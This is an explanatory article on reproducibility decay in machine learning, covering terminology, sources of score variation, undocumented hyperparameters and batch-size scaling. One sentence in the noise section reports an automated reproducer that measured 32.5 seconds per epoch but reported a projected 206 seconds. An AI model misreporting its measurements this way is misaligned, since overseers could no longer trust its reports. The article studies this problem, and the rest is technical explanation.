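# Reproducibility decay in machine-learning research: missing settings, lost code and the recovery of published results

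## What it takes to reproduce a neural-network result

Reproducibility in machine-learning research is the ability of other people to obtain a published result again. Reproducibility decay is the loss of this ability over time, as settings go unrecorded and code, data and software disappear. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn their behaviour from data, and most of its published results are scores, such as the share of photographs that a program labels correctly. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) observed in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that researchers often struggle to obtain each other's results, even though experiments that run entirely on computers should be easier to repeat than experiments in biology or physics.

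### How researchers train and score a network

A neural network is a long formula that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. The formula contains adjustable numbers, the weights. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has about 25.6 million of them. Training is the search for good values. Researchers start from random weights, feed the network examples whose correct answers they know, and measure its mistakes with a loss, a number that falls as the answers improve. For each weight they compute the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and then move the weight a small step downhill. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, write one such update as

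w(t+1) = w(t) − η × (1/n) × Σ ∇l(x, w(t))

Here w(t) stands for the weights after t updates, and ∇l(x, w(t)) for the gradient of the loss on one training example x. The sum runs over a batch of n examples, and n is the batch size. The learning rate η sets the length of the step. The batch size and the learning rate are hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers choose and training does not alter.

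An epoch is one pass through all the training data. ImageNet, the set of labelled photographs on which researchers usually test ResNet-50, has 1.28 million training images, so with a batch size of 256 an epoch takes 5,000 updates and 90 epochs take 450,000. The program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at intervals. A random-number generator determines the starting weights and the order of the images, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. Reusing a seed repeats the same random draws, but the trained network may still differ because different hardware and software round their arithmetic differently.

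In principle, researchers fit a network's weights on training data, compare settings and checkpoints on separate validation data, and keep test data for a final score. But Goyal and many others report ImageNet accuracy on the 50,000 validation images rather than the 100,000 test images. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the network's first choice of label is correct. Top-1 error is the percentage it gets wrong.

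### Rerunning, reimplementing and the words for them

A researcher can try to reproduce a result by running the original code on the original data or by reimplementing the method from the paper. Running the original code checks the published number more directly, but it also repeats any mistake in that code. Pineau and colleagues therefore see value in a fresh implementation even when the code is public. The statistician David Donoho and his co-authors argued that when a fresh implementation gives a different result, nobody can find the cause unless both sides have kept code and data that they can compare in detail.

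Researchers disagree about the meanings of "reproducible" and "replication". *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) traces "reproducible research" to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, whose group at Stanford wanted colleagues to be able to rebuild a paper's figures with a single command. Epidemiologists later reserved "replication" for an independent study with new data. In 2009, a machine-learning workshop paper by Drummond swapped the two words with little justification, and others copied it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers with checked code and data, adopted the swapped meanings in 2016. It switched back in 2020 to agree with other sciences, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020).

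Researchers still don't agree on the terminology. The definitions in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) require newly collected data for replication, so they have no term for testing a result with new code on the original data. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, sorted 101 papers and found eight different concerns that were all called reproducibility. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, proposed the terms "dependent" and "independent" reproducibility.

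| Source | Running the authors' code and data | Writing new code for the same method |
|---|---|---|
| ACM, 2016 to 2020 | replicability | reproducibility |
| ACM, since 2020 | reproducibility | replicability |
| National Academies | reproducibility | replicability, if the data are also new |
| Pineau and colleagues | reproducible | robust, if the data are the same |
| Raff and colleagues | reproducibility | replicability |
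| Desai and colleagues | dependent reproducibility | independent reproducibility |

Barba's practical advice is to define the terms in every piece of writing. From here on they have these meanings:

- *Reproduction* is running the authors' own code, data and settings again to see whether the published number returns.
- *Reimplementation* is writing the method afresh from the paper alone and testing whether its claims hold.
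- *Recovery* is reaching a published result by either route when some of what is needed is missing.
- An *artifact* is anything besides the paper that supports a result: code, data, checkpoints, logs, environment files.
- The *environment* is the operating system, libraries, drivers and hardware on which the code ran.

How a result can be reproduced depends on what the original researchers share. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) describes four levels of sharing: text alone, text with code, text with data, and all three. With text alone, the only option is to reimplement the work.

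### What determines a reported number

A network's accuracy is hard to predict from its name alone. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, found published accuracies for ResNet-50 on ImageNet ranging from 75.2% to 79.5%. They then reached 80.4% by changing only how they trained the network. They treat accuracy as a function of the architecture (the layout of the network's layers), the training setting and measurement noise.

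A fuller list of requirements has ten entries. The first two are the data, with their preprocessing (cropping, resizing, colour changes), and the architecture. Five more concern training: the initialisation, or rule for drawing the starting weights; the optimiser, or rule for turning gradients into updates; the hyperparameters; the length of training; and the seeds. The last three are the selection procedure, or rule for picking the reported configuration, checkpoint or run from all those tried; the evaluation code, which computes the score; and the computing environment, in which all the code runs. Gundersen and colleagues, in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022), distinguish algorithmic factors, which introduce randomness by design, from implementation factors such as software versions and hardware. *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility*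 (2023) compares the computing environment to the laboratory in analytical chemistry.

The original ResNet paper, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), is a fairly careful example of ordinary practice. The table lists what the paper reports about its ImageNet runs.

| Determinant | What the authors state | What a reader must find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
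| Data and preprocessing | ImageNet 2012; random resizing to between 256 and 480 pixels; 224 × 224 crops, some mirrored | Details of the colour changes (in a cited paper) |
| Architecture | A full table of layers | Little, though popular code differs slightly |
| Initialisation | A citation | The formula |
| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent, momentum 0.9 | Which of two common momentum formulas |
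| Hyperparameters | Batch size 256; learning rate 0.1, cut tenfold "when the error plateaus"; weight decay 0.0001 | When the cuts came; how the batch was split among processors |
| Length of training | "Up to" 600,000 updates | The actual stopping point |
| Selection procedure | No rule | Which checkpoint and how many runs |
| Evaluation code | Average over ten crops, or over several image sizes | How test images are resized before the ten crops |
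| Environment | A remark that common libraries suffice | Hardware and software versions |
| Seeds | None | All of them |

The same group's next paper, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), filled some of the gaps. It gives the timing of the learning-rate cuts (epochs 30 and 60) and the split of the batch (32 images on each of eight graphics processors, or GPUs). The split matters because ResNets use batch normalisation, a step that rescales signals inside the network using their average and spread over a group of images. Goyal and colleagues show that changing the size of this group changes the loss that training minimises, even if the total batch stays at 256. They also exempt the batch-normalisation weights from weight decay, a small pull towards zero at each update, and credit that choice to the original ResNet work. The training description by He and colleagues gives a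 single decay value and mentions no exemption.

Other gaps are harder to close. At 5,000 updates per epoch, 600,000 updates make 120 epochs, but Wightman and colleagues list the original recipe at 90, and a careful reader could defend either figure.

Code can also differ from a paper when neither contains an error. According to its documentation, *resnet50* in PyTorch, a standard software library, shrinks the image at a different filter than the original network does within certain blocks. NVIDIA's *ResNet50 v1.5 for PyTorch* reports that this change improves accuracy by about half a percentage point. PyTorch also supplies two sets of trained weights for this model, with accuracies of 76.13% and 80.858%. Test images are resized to 256 pixels for the first set and 232 for the second. A paper that describes its baseline only as "ResNet-50 from PyTorch" could therefore be referring to either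 of two accuracies almost five percentage points apart.

### Departures and noise

When a repeated experiment gives a different number, the cause may be chance or a mistake in the setup. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, separate the two with a small model of measurement:

Y = μ + D + ε

Y is the score that the new attempt produces. μ is the average score expected from carrying out the specified experiment faithfully. D is the shift in that average caused by departures from the specification, such as a wrong learning rate. ε is random variation with an average of zero. The published score is also a single observation, so even a perfect repeat should not be expected to match it exactly.

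Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 100 seeds and found that the random variation ε had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, or 50 of the 50,000 validation images. Suppose the mean accuracy μ is 76.0%, and a reader puts the downsampling step in the wrong place and loses half a point, so D = −0.5. Averaging N runs divides the standard deviation of ε by the square root of N but leaves D unchanged.

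| Number of seeds | Average accuracy to expect | Random error of that average | Distance from μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 0.10 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 75.5% | 0.05 | −0.5 |
| 25 | 75.5% | 0.02 | −0.5 |
| 100 | 75.5% | 0.01 | −0.5 |

Running a hundred seeds reduces random error but does not correct for settings that differ from the original experiment. The extra seeds do help with diagnosis, since a gap between the reproduced and published results that is many times larger than the random error cannot plausibly be due to chance.

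Goyal and colleagues trained ResNet-50 five times and obtained a top-1 error of 23.60%, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The original paper's error was 24.7%, about nine standard deviations higher, which Goyal's team attributes to weaker data augmentation (random alteration of the training images). A public reimplementation, fb.resnet.torch, had an error of 24.01%. Part of that smaller gap probably comes from initialisation. Goyal's team started certain batch-normalisation weights at 0, and when they used the customary value of 1, their error rose to 23.84%, with a standard deviation of 0.18, which puts it within one standard deviation of 24.01%.

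Wang and colleagues use the model to decide whether to accept a score. Five people repeat each experiment independently, and a score is accepted if it falls within about three standard deviations of the five-run average, or within 1% of that average if this range is wider. Applied to Goyal's five runs, the rule gives a range from roughly 23.2% to 24.0%. The 24.01% from fb.resnet.torch is at the edge of this range, and the original 24.7% is well outside it.

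A matching result is weaker evidence than it seems, because D adds together the effects of separate departures from the original experiment. If one departure lowers the score by half a point and another raises it by half a point, the score still matches the published one. Wang and colleagues therefore inspect the execution records as well as the score. In one of their cases, an automated reproducer measured 32.5 seconds for an epoch but reported a projected 206 seconds, and both figures fell within the accepted range.

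The model also depends on knowing what the specified experiment was. Wang and colleagues give the paper priority over the code when the two conflict, and in one case they found a learning rate of 0.0001 in the paper and 0.001 in the code. If the original experiment used the code's value, a reader who followed the paper exactly would have D = 0 by definition but could still miss the published score. Reporting only the best run can cause a similar problem. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) reports an average accuracy of 90.7% and a best of 91.4% across random seeds on CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection. If only the best score were published, without saying how it was chosen, the target for later readers would be 0.7 points above the average.

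ε is not always small. Desai and colleagues cite an experiment by Pham and colleagues in which 16 training runs of LeNet5, a small and old network, with identical settings ended with accuracies between 8.6% and 99.0%. A reader comparing a single run with a published number could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on the run.

### Information never recorded and information lost

Readers depart from the original experiment when they lack information and have to guess. One reason they lack it is that the authors may never have recorded it. The National Academies point out that researchers make many decisions about data and parameter settings during a study, and that most scientists do not use the tools that could capture them. If a seed or a stopping point was never recorded, a reader can only ask the authors, while they still remember, or search for values that reproduce the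 result.

Sometimes researchers record the information needed to reproduce a result, but it later becomes unavailable or unusable because a code repository closes, a dataset goes offline, or a library version no longer installs. The National Academies found that archives for such material are inconsistently maintained across journals, institutions and disciplines. Packaging the software in a container can protect against some of these losses, but it cannot recover settings that nobody recorded.

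When a paper cites code instead of stating a setting, that setting can later be lost. *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced a successor to ResNet, states the batch size, weight decay and starting learning rate, but refers to the schedule in fb.resnet.torch for the timing of the learning-rate cuts. If that repository disappears, the timing can be recovered only if someone has copied it elsewhere.

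Raff and colleagues distinguish repeating a result at the time of the work from repeating it years later, when people, code and data have changed. They call the second problem maintainability, and 12.9% of the 101 papers they sorted were mainly about it.

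## Hyperparameters that papers leave out

When a paper omits a hyperparameter, readers who reimplement the method often use their software library's default without noticing. Defaults differ between libraries and may not match the value in the original experiments.

### How library defaults change a result

Adam is a widely used optimiser that gives each weight its own step size. Apart from a correction that matters mainly in the first updates, it changes a weight by

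−η × m / (√v + ε)

The Adam optimizer, which adjusts a model's weights during training, uses a small constant, ε (epsilon), to prevent division by zero. The default for ε is 10⁻⁸ in PyTorch and 10⁻⁷ in TensorFlow, two standard machine-learning libraries. The official code for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a method for training programs by trial and error, uses 10⁻⁵. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) reports that this value does not appear in the PPO paper and that users of the code cannot change it through the program's settings.

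For most weights the choice of ε makes little difference. If √v is 10⁻², even PPO's value shortens the step by only 0.1%. But for a weight with very small gradients, such as one with √v at 10⁻⁵, PPO's ε halves the step, while PyTorch's default barely changes it.

Batch normalisation has a setting called momentum, which PyTorch and TensorFlow define in opposite ways. During training, a batch-normalisation layer keeps running averages of the mean and spread of its signals, which it later uses to process test data. Momentum controls how quickly these averages change. PyTorch multiplies the newest batch's mean and spread by the momentum, whereas TensorFlow multiplies the old averages by it. The default in Keras' *BatchNormalization layer* (Keras is an interface for building networks on TensorFlow and other libraries) also differs from PyTorch's.

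| Library | New running average | Default momentum | Share of the old average kept at each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | (1 − momentum) × old + momentum × batch | 0.1 | 90% |
| Keras | momentum × old + (1 − momentum) × batch | 0.99 | 99% |

Suppose a paper written with TensorFlow gives the batch-normalization momentum as 0.9. A reader who types 0.9 into PyTorch keeps only 10% of the old average at each update, so the values used at test time come almost entirely from the last batch or two. The two libraries' defaults don't match either. A batch's influence falls below 1% of its original size after 44 updates in PyTorch and after 459 in Keras, TensorFlow's high-level API. MindSpore's *Function Differences with torch.nn.BatchNorm2d* documents a similar mismatch for a third library, whose default momentum is 0.9 against PyTorch's 0.1.

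PPO's official code also draws the starting weights by orthogonal initialisation and multiplies them by different factors in different layers. The instructions for this are in a file that belongs to another algorithm. The code lowers the learning rate linearly to zero, from 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for Atari video games and from 3 × 10⁻⁴ for simulated robots. A reader who used a library's default initialisation and a constant learning rate would train a different agent.

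### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Much of the evidence on omitted settings comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that includes PPO. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in a game or simulation and receives numerical rewards. Researchers usually report the average total reward the agent collects after training.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots, changing one setting at a time and running each configuration with five random seeds. Some changes greatly reduced performance. When they enlarged PPO's policy network, the part that chooses actions, from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300, the average reward fell from 2,201 to −1,180 on the running robot HalfCheetah and from 2,790 to 61 on the one-legged robot Hopper. With the larger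 network, each update changed the agent's behaviour about 34 times as much on one standard measure. Henderson and colleagues suggest that other settings, such as the learning rate, may need to change to compensate.

They also compared three public implementations of Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an older method that limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour. The table gives their average rewards, with standard errors, for the same network size.

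| TRPO program | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |

The Baselines program did worst on one robot and best on the other. In a supplementary comparison, rllab averaged 3,576 on HalfCheetah and Baselines averaged 1,046, so the size of the gap also depends on the details of the experiment. The programs differed in method as well as coding style. For example, the rllab version offered only a simple linear formula for predicting future rewards, while the others used a neural network.

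Chance explains part of the variation, but probably not all of it. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Standard errors therefore understate the uncertainty in five-seed averages, but the gap between 1,939 and 205 is still very large.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) identified nine adjustments in the PPO code that the PPO paper barely described or left out, such as dividing rewards by a running standard deviation and limiting the size of gradients. They tested four of these in all 16 on-and-off combinations on two simulated robots, with five seeds and a new search for the best learning rate each time. PPO reached its highest rewards only with three of the four: reward scaling, an unusual initialisation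 and a falling learning rate.

These adjustments also changed the comparison between PPO and TRPO. Many researchers believed that PPO did better because of clipping, a rule meant to keep each update small. Engstrom and colleagues tested both methods with and without the adjustments, averaging each result over at least 80 agents.

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the adjustments | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
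| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the adjustments | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

When only PPO has the adjustments, it leads TRPO by 501 points on the walking robot Walker2d. When both methods have them, PPO's lead shrinks to 242 points on Walker2d and 47 on Hopper, and TRPO leads by 224 on Humanoid. Engstrom's team searched for the best adjustments for TRPO but took PPO's from the existing code, which may favour TRPO. Even so, comparing the standard programs mixes the effect of clipping with that of the adjustments, and a reader of only the PPO paper would have little reason to suspect this.

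Naming the official program does not identify the settings used, because OpenAI revised the program several times. The ICLR Blog Track post lists average scores on the Atari game Breakout of 274.8 from the paper, 114.3 from a 2018 version of the code and 409.3 from the 2020 version. To match the 2020 version, the post's authors needed 37 details, of which 13 applied to every task and the rest to particular kinds of task. When a time limit cuts a game short, the 2020 program ignores the rewards that would have followed. The post's authors think this is a mistake, but they copied it to stay faithful to the original.

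### Recent tests of the same problem

Results still differed between well-established libraries in 2025. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran five PPO implementations with the same hyperparameters on 56 Atari games, training five agents per game with each. Three implementations scored above a professional human player in 50% of their runs. The other two did so in less than 15%, and Hundal's team suspects they have serious bugs.

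The three stronger programs still differed significantly in nine games. In three of these games, the cause was a default outside the PPO algorithm. One program ran the games with an older software package, Gym, which let a game continue past 108,000 frames. The other two used its successor, Gymnasium, which stopped games at that point. When Hundal and colleagues imposed the same limit everywhere, the first program's average on Atlantis dropped from about 2.09 million to 848,000, close to the others' 881,000 and 946,000. A hyperparameter table would be unlikely to include such a limit. Hundal and colleagues also tested two differences in how the programs handled gradients, but neither explained the gaps. The differences in the other six games remain unexplained.

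Hyperparameter recommendations can depend on the implementation. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), by Riashat Islam and co-authors, attributed differences in the reported scores for the same baselines to under-reported hyperparameters, and recommended settings for DDPG, a reinforcement-learning method. Hundal and colleagues repeated three of its experiments with a different DDPG implementation. The recommended batch size was still the best, but the recommended network size tied with one alternative, and leaving the rewards unscaled no longer gave an advantage.

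Studies that use language models have a similar problem with the settings that control how a trained model generates text. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) examined 18 software-engineering studies that looked fit for reproduction. Three did not set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, and only ten set top-p and top-k, which restrict the choice to likelier words. Only five studies turned out to be fit for reproduction, and the researchers could not fully reproduce any of them. Missing settings were probably a minor cause, since the researchers also ran into missing scripts and models that the provider had withdrawn.

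### How often settings are missing

At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018, Joelle Pineau presented a survey of 50 reinforcement-learning papers from major conferences. *Improving Reproducible Deep Learning Workflows with DeepDIVA* (Alberti, Pondenkandath et al., 2019) reprinted the results. About 90% of the papers gave all the hyperparameters for their own method, but only 60% did so for the baselines, the existing methods used for comparison. About 55% linked to code, and 20% explained how the authors chose their settings.

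The gap between 90% and 60% matters because a new method's advantage depends on how well the baseline performed, and readers who do not know the baseline's settings cannot tell whether it was tuned properly. The 90% figure may also be too high, because a surveyor can judge whether a list is complete only by comparing it with the settings that people normally report. A paper could pass this test while omitting Adam's ε or a limit on game length.

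In *Reproducibility Requires Consolidated Artifacts*, Fostiropoulos, Brown and Itti (2023) investigated why attempts to repeat earlier work fail. They read 142 such attempts published in the journal *ReScience C* and examined 204 code repositories, 132 from the repeat attempts and 72 from the original studies. Of the attempts, 80.99% succeeded, 9.15% succeeded in part and 9.86% failed. The failures lacked hyperparameter details 19.91% more often than the successes, and code 15.79% more often. But only 14 attempts failed, so a few different cases could change these figures considerably.

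Fostiropoulos and colleagues found that 71 of the 142 original studies scattered their hyperparameters across the text, the code and the program's default arguments. Reproduction attempts that took the values from the text failed at a higher rate than those that took them from the code. Keeping all the settings in one configuration file correlated weakly with success (r = 0.15).

Hyperparameters are only part of what a reader needs to reproduce a paper's results. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) counts them as 17.2% of the individual requirements for reproducing a set of papers. Other requirements concern evaluation, such as how many test episodes and seeds to average. Even when an appendix table lists every hyperparameter, it is often unclear which row belongs to which experiment.

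### A sentiment score that depended on the order of the reviews

Omitting a hyperparameter can have consequences beyond a slightly different number. *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents* (Le and Mikolov, 2014) introduced the paragraph vector, a list of numbers that represents a whole document. The program gives each document its own vector and adjusts it by gradient descent until it helps predict the document's words. A separate classifier then uses the vector to judge, for example, whether a film review is positive or negative.

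Le and Mikolov tested their method on reviews from the film website IMDB, with 25,000 labelled reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. It misclassified 7.42% of the test reviews, compared with 8.78% for the best earlier method, which counted words and pairs of words. They reported the length of the vectors (400 numbers each), the window of ten words, the treatment of short reviews and the size of the classifier. They did not report the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the order in which the program read the reviews.

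Later that year, Mikolov also co-authored a paper that tested the paragraph vector again. *Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews* (Mesnil, Mikolov and colleagues, 2014) reached only 88.73% accuracy with the team's own program, making about 960 more mistakes on the test reviews than in the original result. That was worse than the 91.87% scored by the team's improved word-counting method.

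Following advice from Quoc Le, Mesnil's team then switched to hierarchical softmax, a fast way to calculate word probabilities that the original paper does describe. Their accuracy rose to 92.6%, but only when they did not shuffle the training and test reviews, and they said in a footnote that they "consider this result to be invalid."

The footnote does not explain why the order mattered. The likely reason is that the unshuffled files grouped reviews by label, positive or negative. The program computes the vectors for the test reviews by gradient descent, so reviews that it processes close together may end up with similar vectors whatever their words, and a review's place in the file could then reveal its label. Mesnil's team showed this dependence in their own program. The footnote does not prove that Le and Mikolov's program had the same fault, but the close match between 92.6% and 92.58%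 makes it likely.

A reproduction would probably have repeated the problem along with the published number. The paper did not specify whether to shuffle the reviews, and the reimplementation exposed the problem because Mesnil's team shuffled them.

Years later, another mistake raised a score on the same IMDB reviews. A published model that combined word counts with document vectors had a reported accuracy of 97.42%. *The Document Vectors Using Cosine Similarity Revisited* (2022) traced the figure to code that joined the word counts of one review to the vector of a different review with the same label, so the classifier in effect had two reviews from which to predict one label. After the correction, accuracy was 93.68%. The error was found because the original code was available, and a hyperparameter table would not have revealed it.

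### Why authors leave settings out

Papers leave out settings partly for lack of space. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, which argues for making published results easier to check, write that because of page limits, some details commonly appear only in the code. Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Machine Learning*, add that some journals and conferences do not encourage supplementary material. They also write that pressure to publish quickly and a preference for positive results lead authors to present only selected details of their experiments.

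Authors may also not know that a setting exists, because researchers often build on someone else's code and inherit its values. Anyone who starts from PPO's official code, for example, trains with Adam's ε set to 10⁻⁵ without having chosen it, and has no particular reason to report it.

Other values disappear because researchers change them by hand. Alberti and colleagues expect most researchers to recognise the problem of being unable to reproduce a result from a few edits ago because someone has changed a number in the code or switched off a line. If nobody saved the earlier version, even the paper's authors may not know which value produced the published score.

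Companies sometimes withhold details for legal or security reasons, or to slow competitors. Hicsonmez and colleagues consider this hard to defend in a scientific paper. They argue that secrecy gains the company only a little time if the paper contains enough information for a reimplementation, and that the paper has little scientific value if it doesn't. They also describe authors who raise a benchmark score with extra processing, such as combining several models, and barely mention it.

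### Whether a sound method should depend on them

An author might argue that small settings do not belong in a paper, because a sound method should work under any reasonable choice. On this view, a method that works with only one value of ε is fragile, and a longer table would only help other people repeat a fragile result. Henderson and colleagues partly share this ideal. They call for "hyperparameter agnostic" algorithms, which would adapt their own settings so that nobody could win a comparison by tuning one method better than another.

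Some details matter little. In the tests by Hundal and colleagues, removing the differences in gradient handling changed nothing important. The ICLR Blog Track post cites a large study by Andrychowicz and colleagues in which lowering the learning rate during training gave relatively small improvements on four of five tasks.

Researchers learn which settings matter by running experiments, and they need to know the settings before they can vary them. Engstrom's team found that initialisation and a falling learning rate were essential for PPO's best rewards, although both look like minor details. Most published claims also concern particular scores. When a paper reports that one method beats another by 10%, the settings of both are part of the claim, even if a better method would have made them irrelevant.

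Authors can show that their method is robust by reporting scores over a range of settings. The evidence is strongest when independent researchers choose different values for the unreported settings and still obtain the claimed result, because this shows that the exact values did not matter much. If they fail, they cannot tell whether the method is fragile or they guessed badly.

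## Missing batch sizes

Readers need the batch size to interpret other numbers in a paper. Without it, they cannot tell whether a learning rate of 0.1 is well chosen or far too low, or whether 90 epochs means 450,000 updates or 14,000.

### Epochs and updates

Each update uses one batch, so the length of training in updates is

updates = epochs × examples / batch size

*Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (Shallue, Lee et al., 2018) gives the number of ImageNet training images as 1,281,167. Training for 90 epochs therefore processes about 115.3 million images, which takes about 450,000 updates at a batch size of 256, 113,000 at 1,024 and 14,000 at 8,192.

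The same problem arises when a paper gives the length of training in updates. The original ResNet paper's 600,000 updates make 120 epochs at its batch size of 256, but would make only 30 at a batch size of 64. The timing of learning-rate cuts also changes. A cut after 150,000 updates comes at epoch 30 with batches of 256, but at epoch 120 with batches of 1,024, after a 90-epoch run would have ended.

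The formula assumes that an epoch is a full pass through the data, but some researchers define it differently. *Autoassociative Learning of Structural Representations for Modeling and Classification in Medical Imaging* (2024) defines an epoch as 32 batches of 32 images, or 1,024 of the 10,915 training images, so that the model can be evaluated more often. With the usual definition, the formula would give 341 updates per epoch instead of 32.

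Training programs also differ in how they handle a last batch that is smaller than the rest. *MOMO* (2021), which describes a system for sorting medical scans, reports dropping such batches because uneven batches made batch normalisation work less well. Dropping them removes only 90 updates from a 90-epoch ImageNet run, but with 50 images and a batch size of 24 it cuts each epoch from three updates to two.

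### Gradient noise and the linear scaling rule

The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the training data. Its random error shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so going from 256 to 1,024 images halves it. *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (2017) describes the resulting fluctuations in training with a noise scale:

g = η × (N/B − 1) ≈ η × N/B

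Here η is the learning rate, N the number of training examples and B the batch size. The approximation holds when B is much smaller than N. On ImageNet, a learning rate of 0.1 gives a noise scale of about 500 at a batch size of 256 and 125 at 1,024. Raising the learning rate to 0.4 at the larger batch size brings it back to 500.

This agrees with the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by k when the batch size grows by k. Goyal and colleagues explain the rule by comparing k updates on small batches with one update on a batch k times as large. If the gradients barely change during the k updates, four steps at a learning rate of 0.1 move the weights about as far as one step at 0.4 on a batch four times as large.

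The assumption fails early in training, when the network changes quickly. Goyal's team therefore used a gradual warm-up, raising the learning rate in equal steps from the small-batch value to the full value over five epochs. They trained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs on up to 256 GPUs, with 32 images on each, and ran each setting in the table five times.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Method | Top-1 error |
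|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | Baseline | 23.60% ± 0.12 |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | Linear rule, gradual warm-up | 23.74% ± 0.09 |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | Linear rule, no warm-up | 24.84% ± 0.37 |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | Linear rule, five epochs at 0.1 first | 25.88% ± 0.56 |
| 8,192 | 0.57 | Square-root rule, gradual warm-up | 26.22% ± 0.03 |
| 8,192 | 0.1 | Learning rate unchanged | 41.67% ± 0.10 |

The last row shows what can happen when a reader copies a learning rate of 0.1 and 90 epochs from a paper but uses the wrong batch size. The error rises by 18 percentage points because the network takes 1/32 as many steps and the steps are no larger. Smaller mistakes do much less harm. At a batch size of 256, halving the learning rate raised the error by 0.32 points and doubling it raised the error by 0.08. By the linear rule, a batch size that is wrong by a factor of two should do similarly little harm.

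The rule held for batch sizes from 64 to about 8,192. Beyond that the error rose, and above 65,536 training diverged, meaning the loss grew out of control. But the limit depends on the rest of the training setup. In *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, Akiba and Suzuki (2017) trained ResNet-50 with a batch size of about 32,000 and reached 74.9% accuracy in 90 epochs. They used a different optimiser at the start, a slower initial schedule and modified batch normalisation. Their accuracy was still about 1.4 points below what Goyal's team reached at 8,192.

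### The square-root rule for Adam

For Adam, researchers often multiply the learning rate by the square root of k instead. Adam divides each step by √v, the typical size of recent gradients. When noise makes up most of the gradient, a batch four times as large halves √v, so Adam's steps double even at the same learning rate. Doubling the learning rate as well gives the fourfold increase that the linear rule requires. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) derived the square-root rule for Adam and the related optimiser RMSprop, and confirmed it in experiments on images and text.

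The learning rates given by the two rules soon diverge as the batch size grows. The default settings for OLMo 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, are a batch size of 512 and a learning rate of 0.0004. At a batch size of 4,096, the square-root rule gives a learning rate of about 0.0011 and the linear rule gives 0.0032.

The square-root argument weakens when batches are so large that noise no longer dominates, because √v then stops shrinking. The theory is also unsettled. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) derives a range of possible rules for adaptive optimisers, including the square-root rule. According to *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024), a scaling rule can leave the equation describing training unchanged but alter its starting conditions, so the rule may not preserve the whole course of training.

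### Conflicting findings about large batches

Researchers long disagreed about whether large batches make networks less accurate. Shallue and colleagues tested this with 168,160 trained models, covering 35 combinations of network, optimiser and dataset. They tuned the learning rate, momentum and schedule separately for each batch size, usually with 100 trials, and counted the updates needed to reach a fixed error on validation data.

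In every combination, doubling the batch size at first halved the number of updates needed, but the benefit then shrank and eventually disappeared. The batch size at which it began to shrink ranged from 16 to 8,192, so a value that works well for one network may be wasteful for another.

Shallue's team traced much of the earlier disagreement to how researchers had set up comparisons. Some had tuned the learning rate at one batch size and used a scaling rule to set it for the others, which favours the size they tuned. Others had trained every batch size for the same number of epochs, which favours small batches because they get more updates. Fixing the number of updates instead favours large batches because they process more data.

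In one earlier study, a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with plain gradient descent for a fixed number of epochs became less accurate at batch sizes above 16. Shallue's team confirmed that the full benefit of larger batches ended at 16 with this optimiser, but found that it continued up to 256 with a form of momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next.

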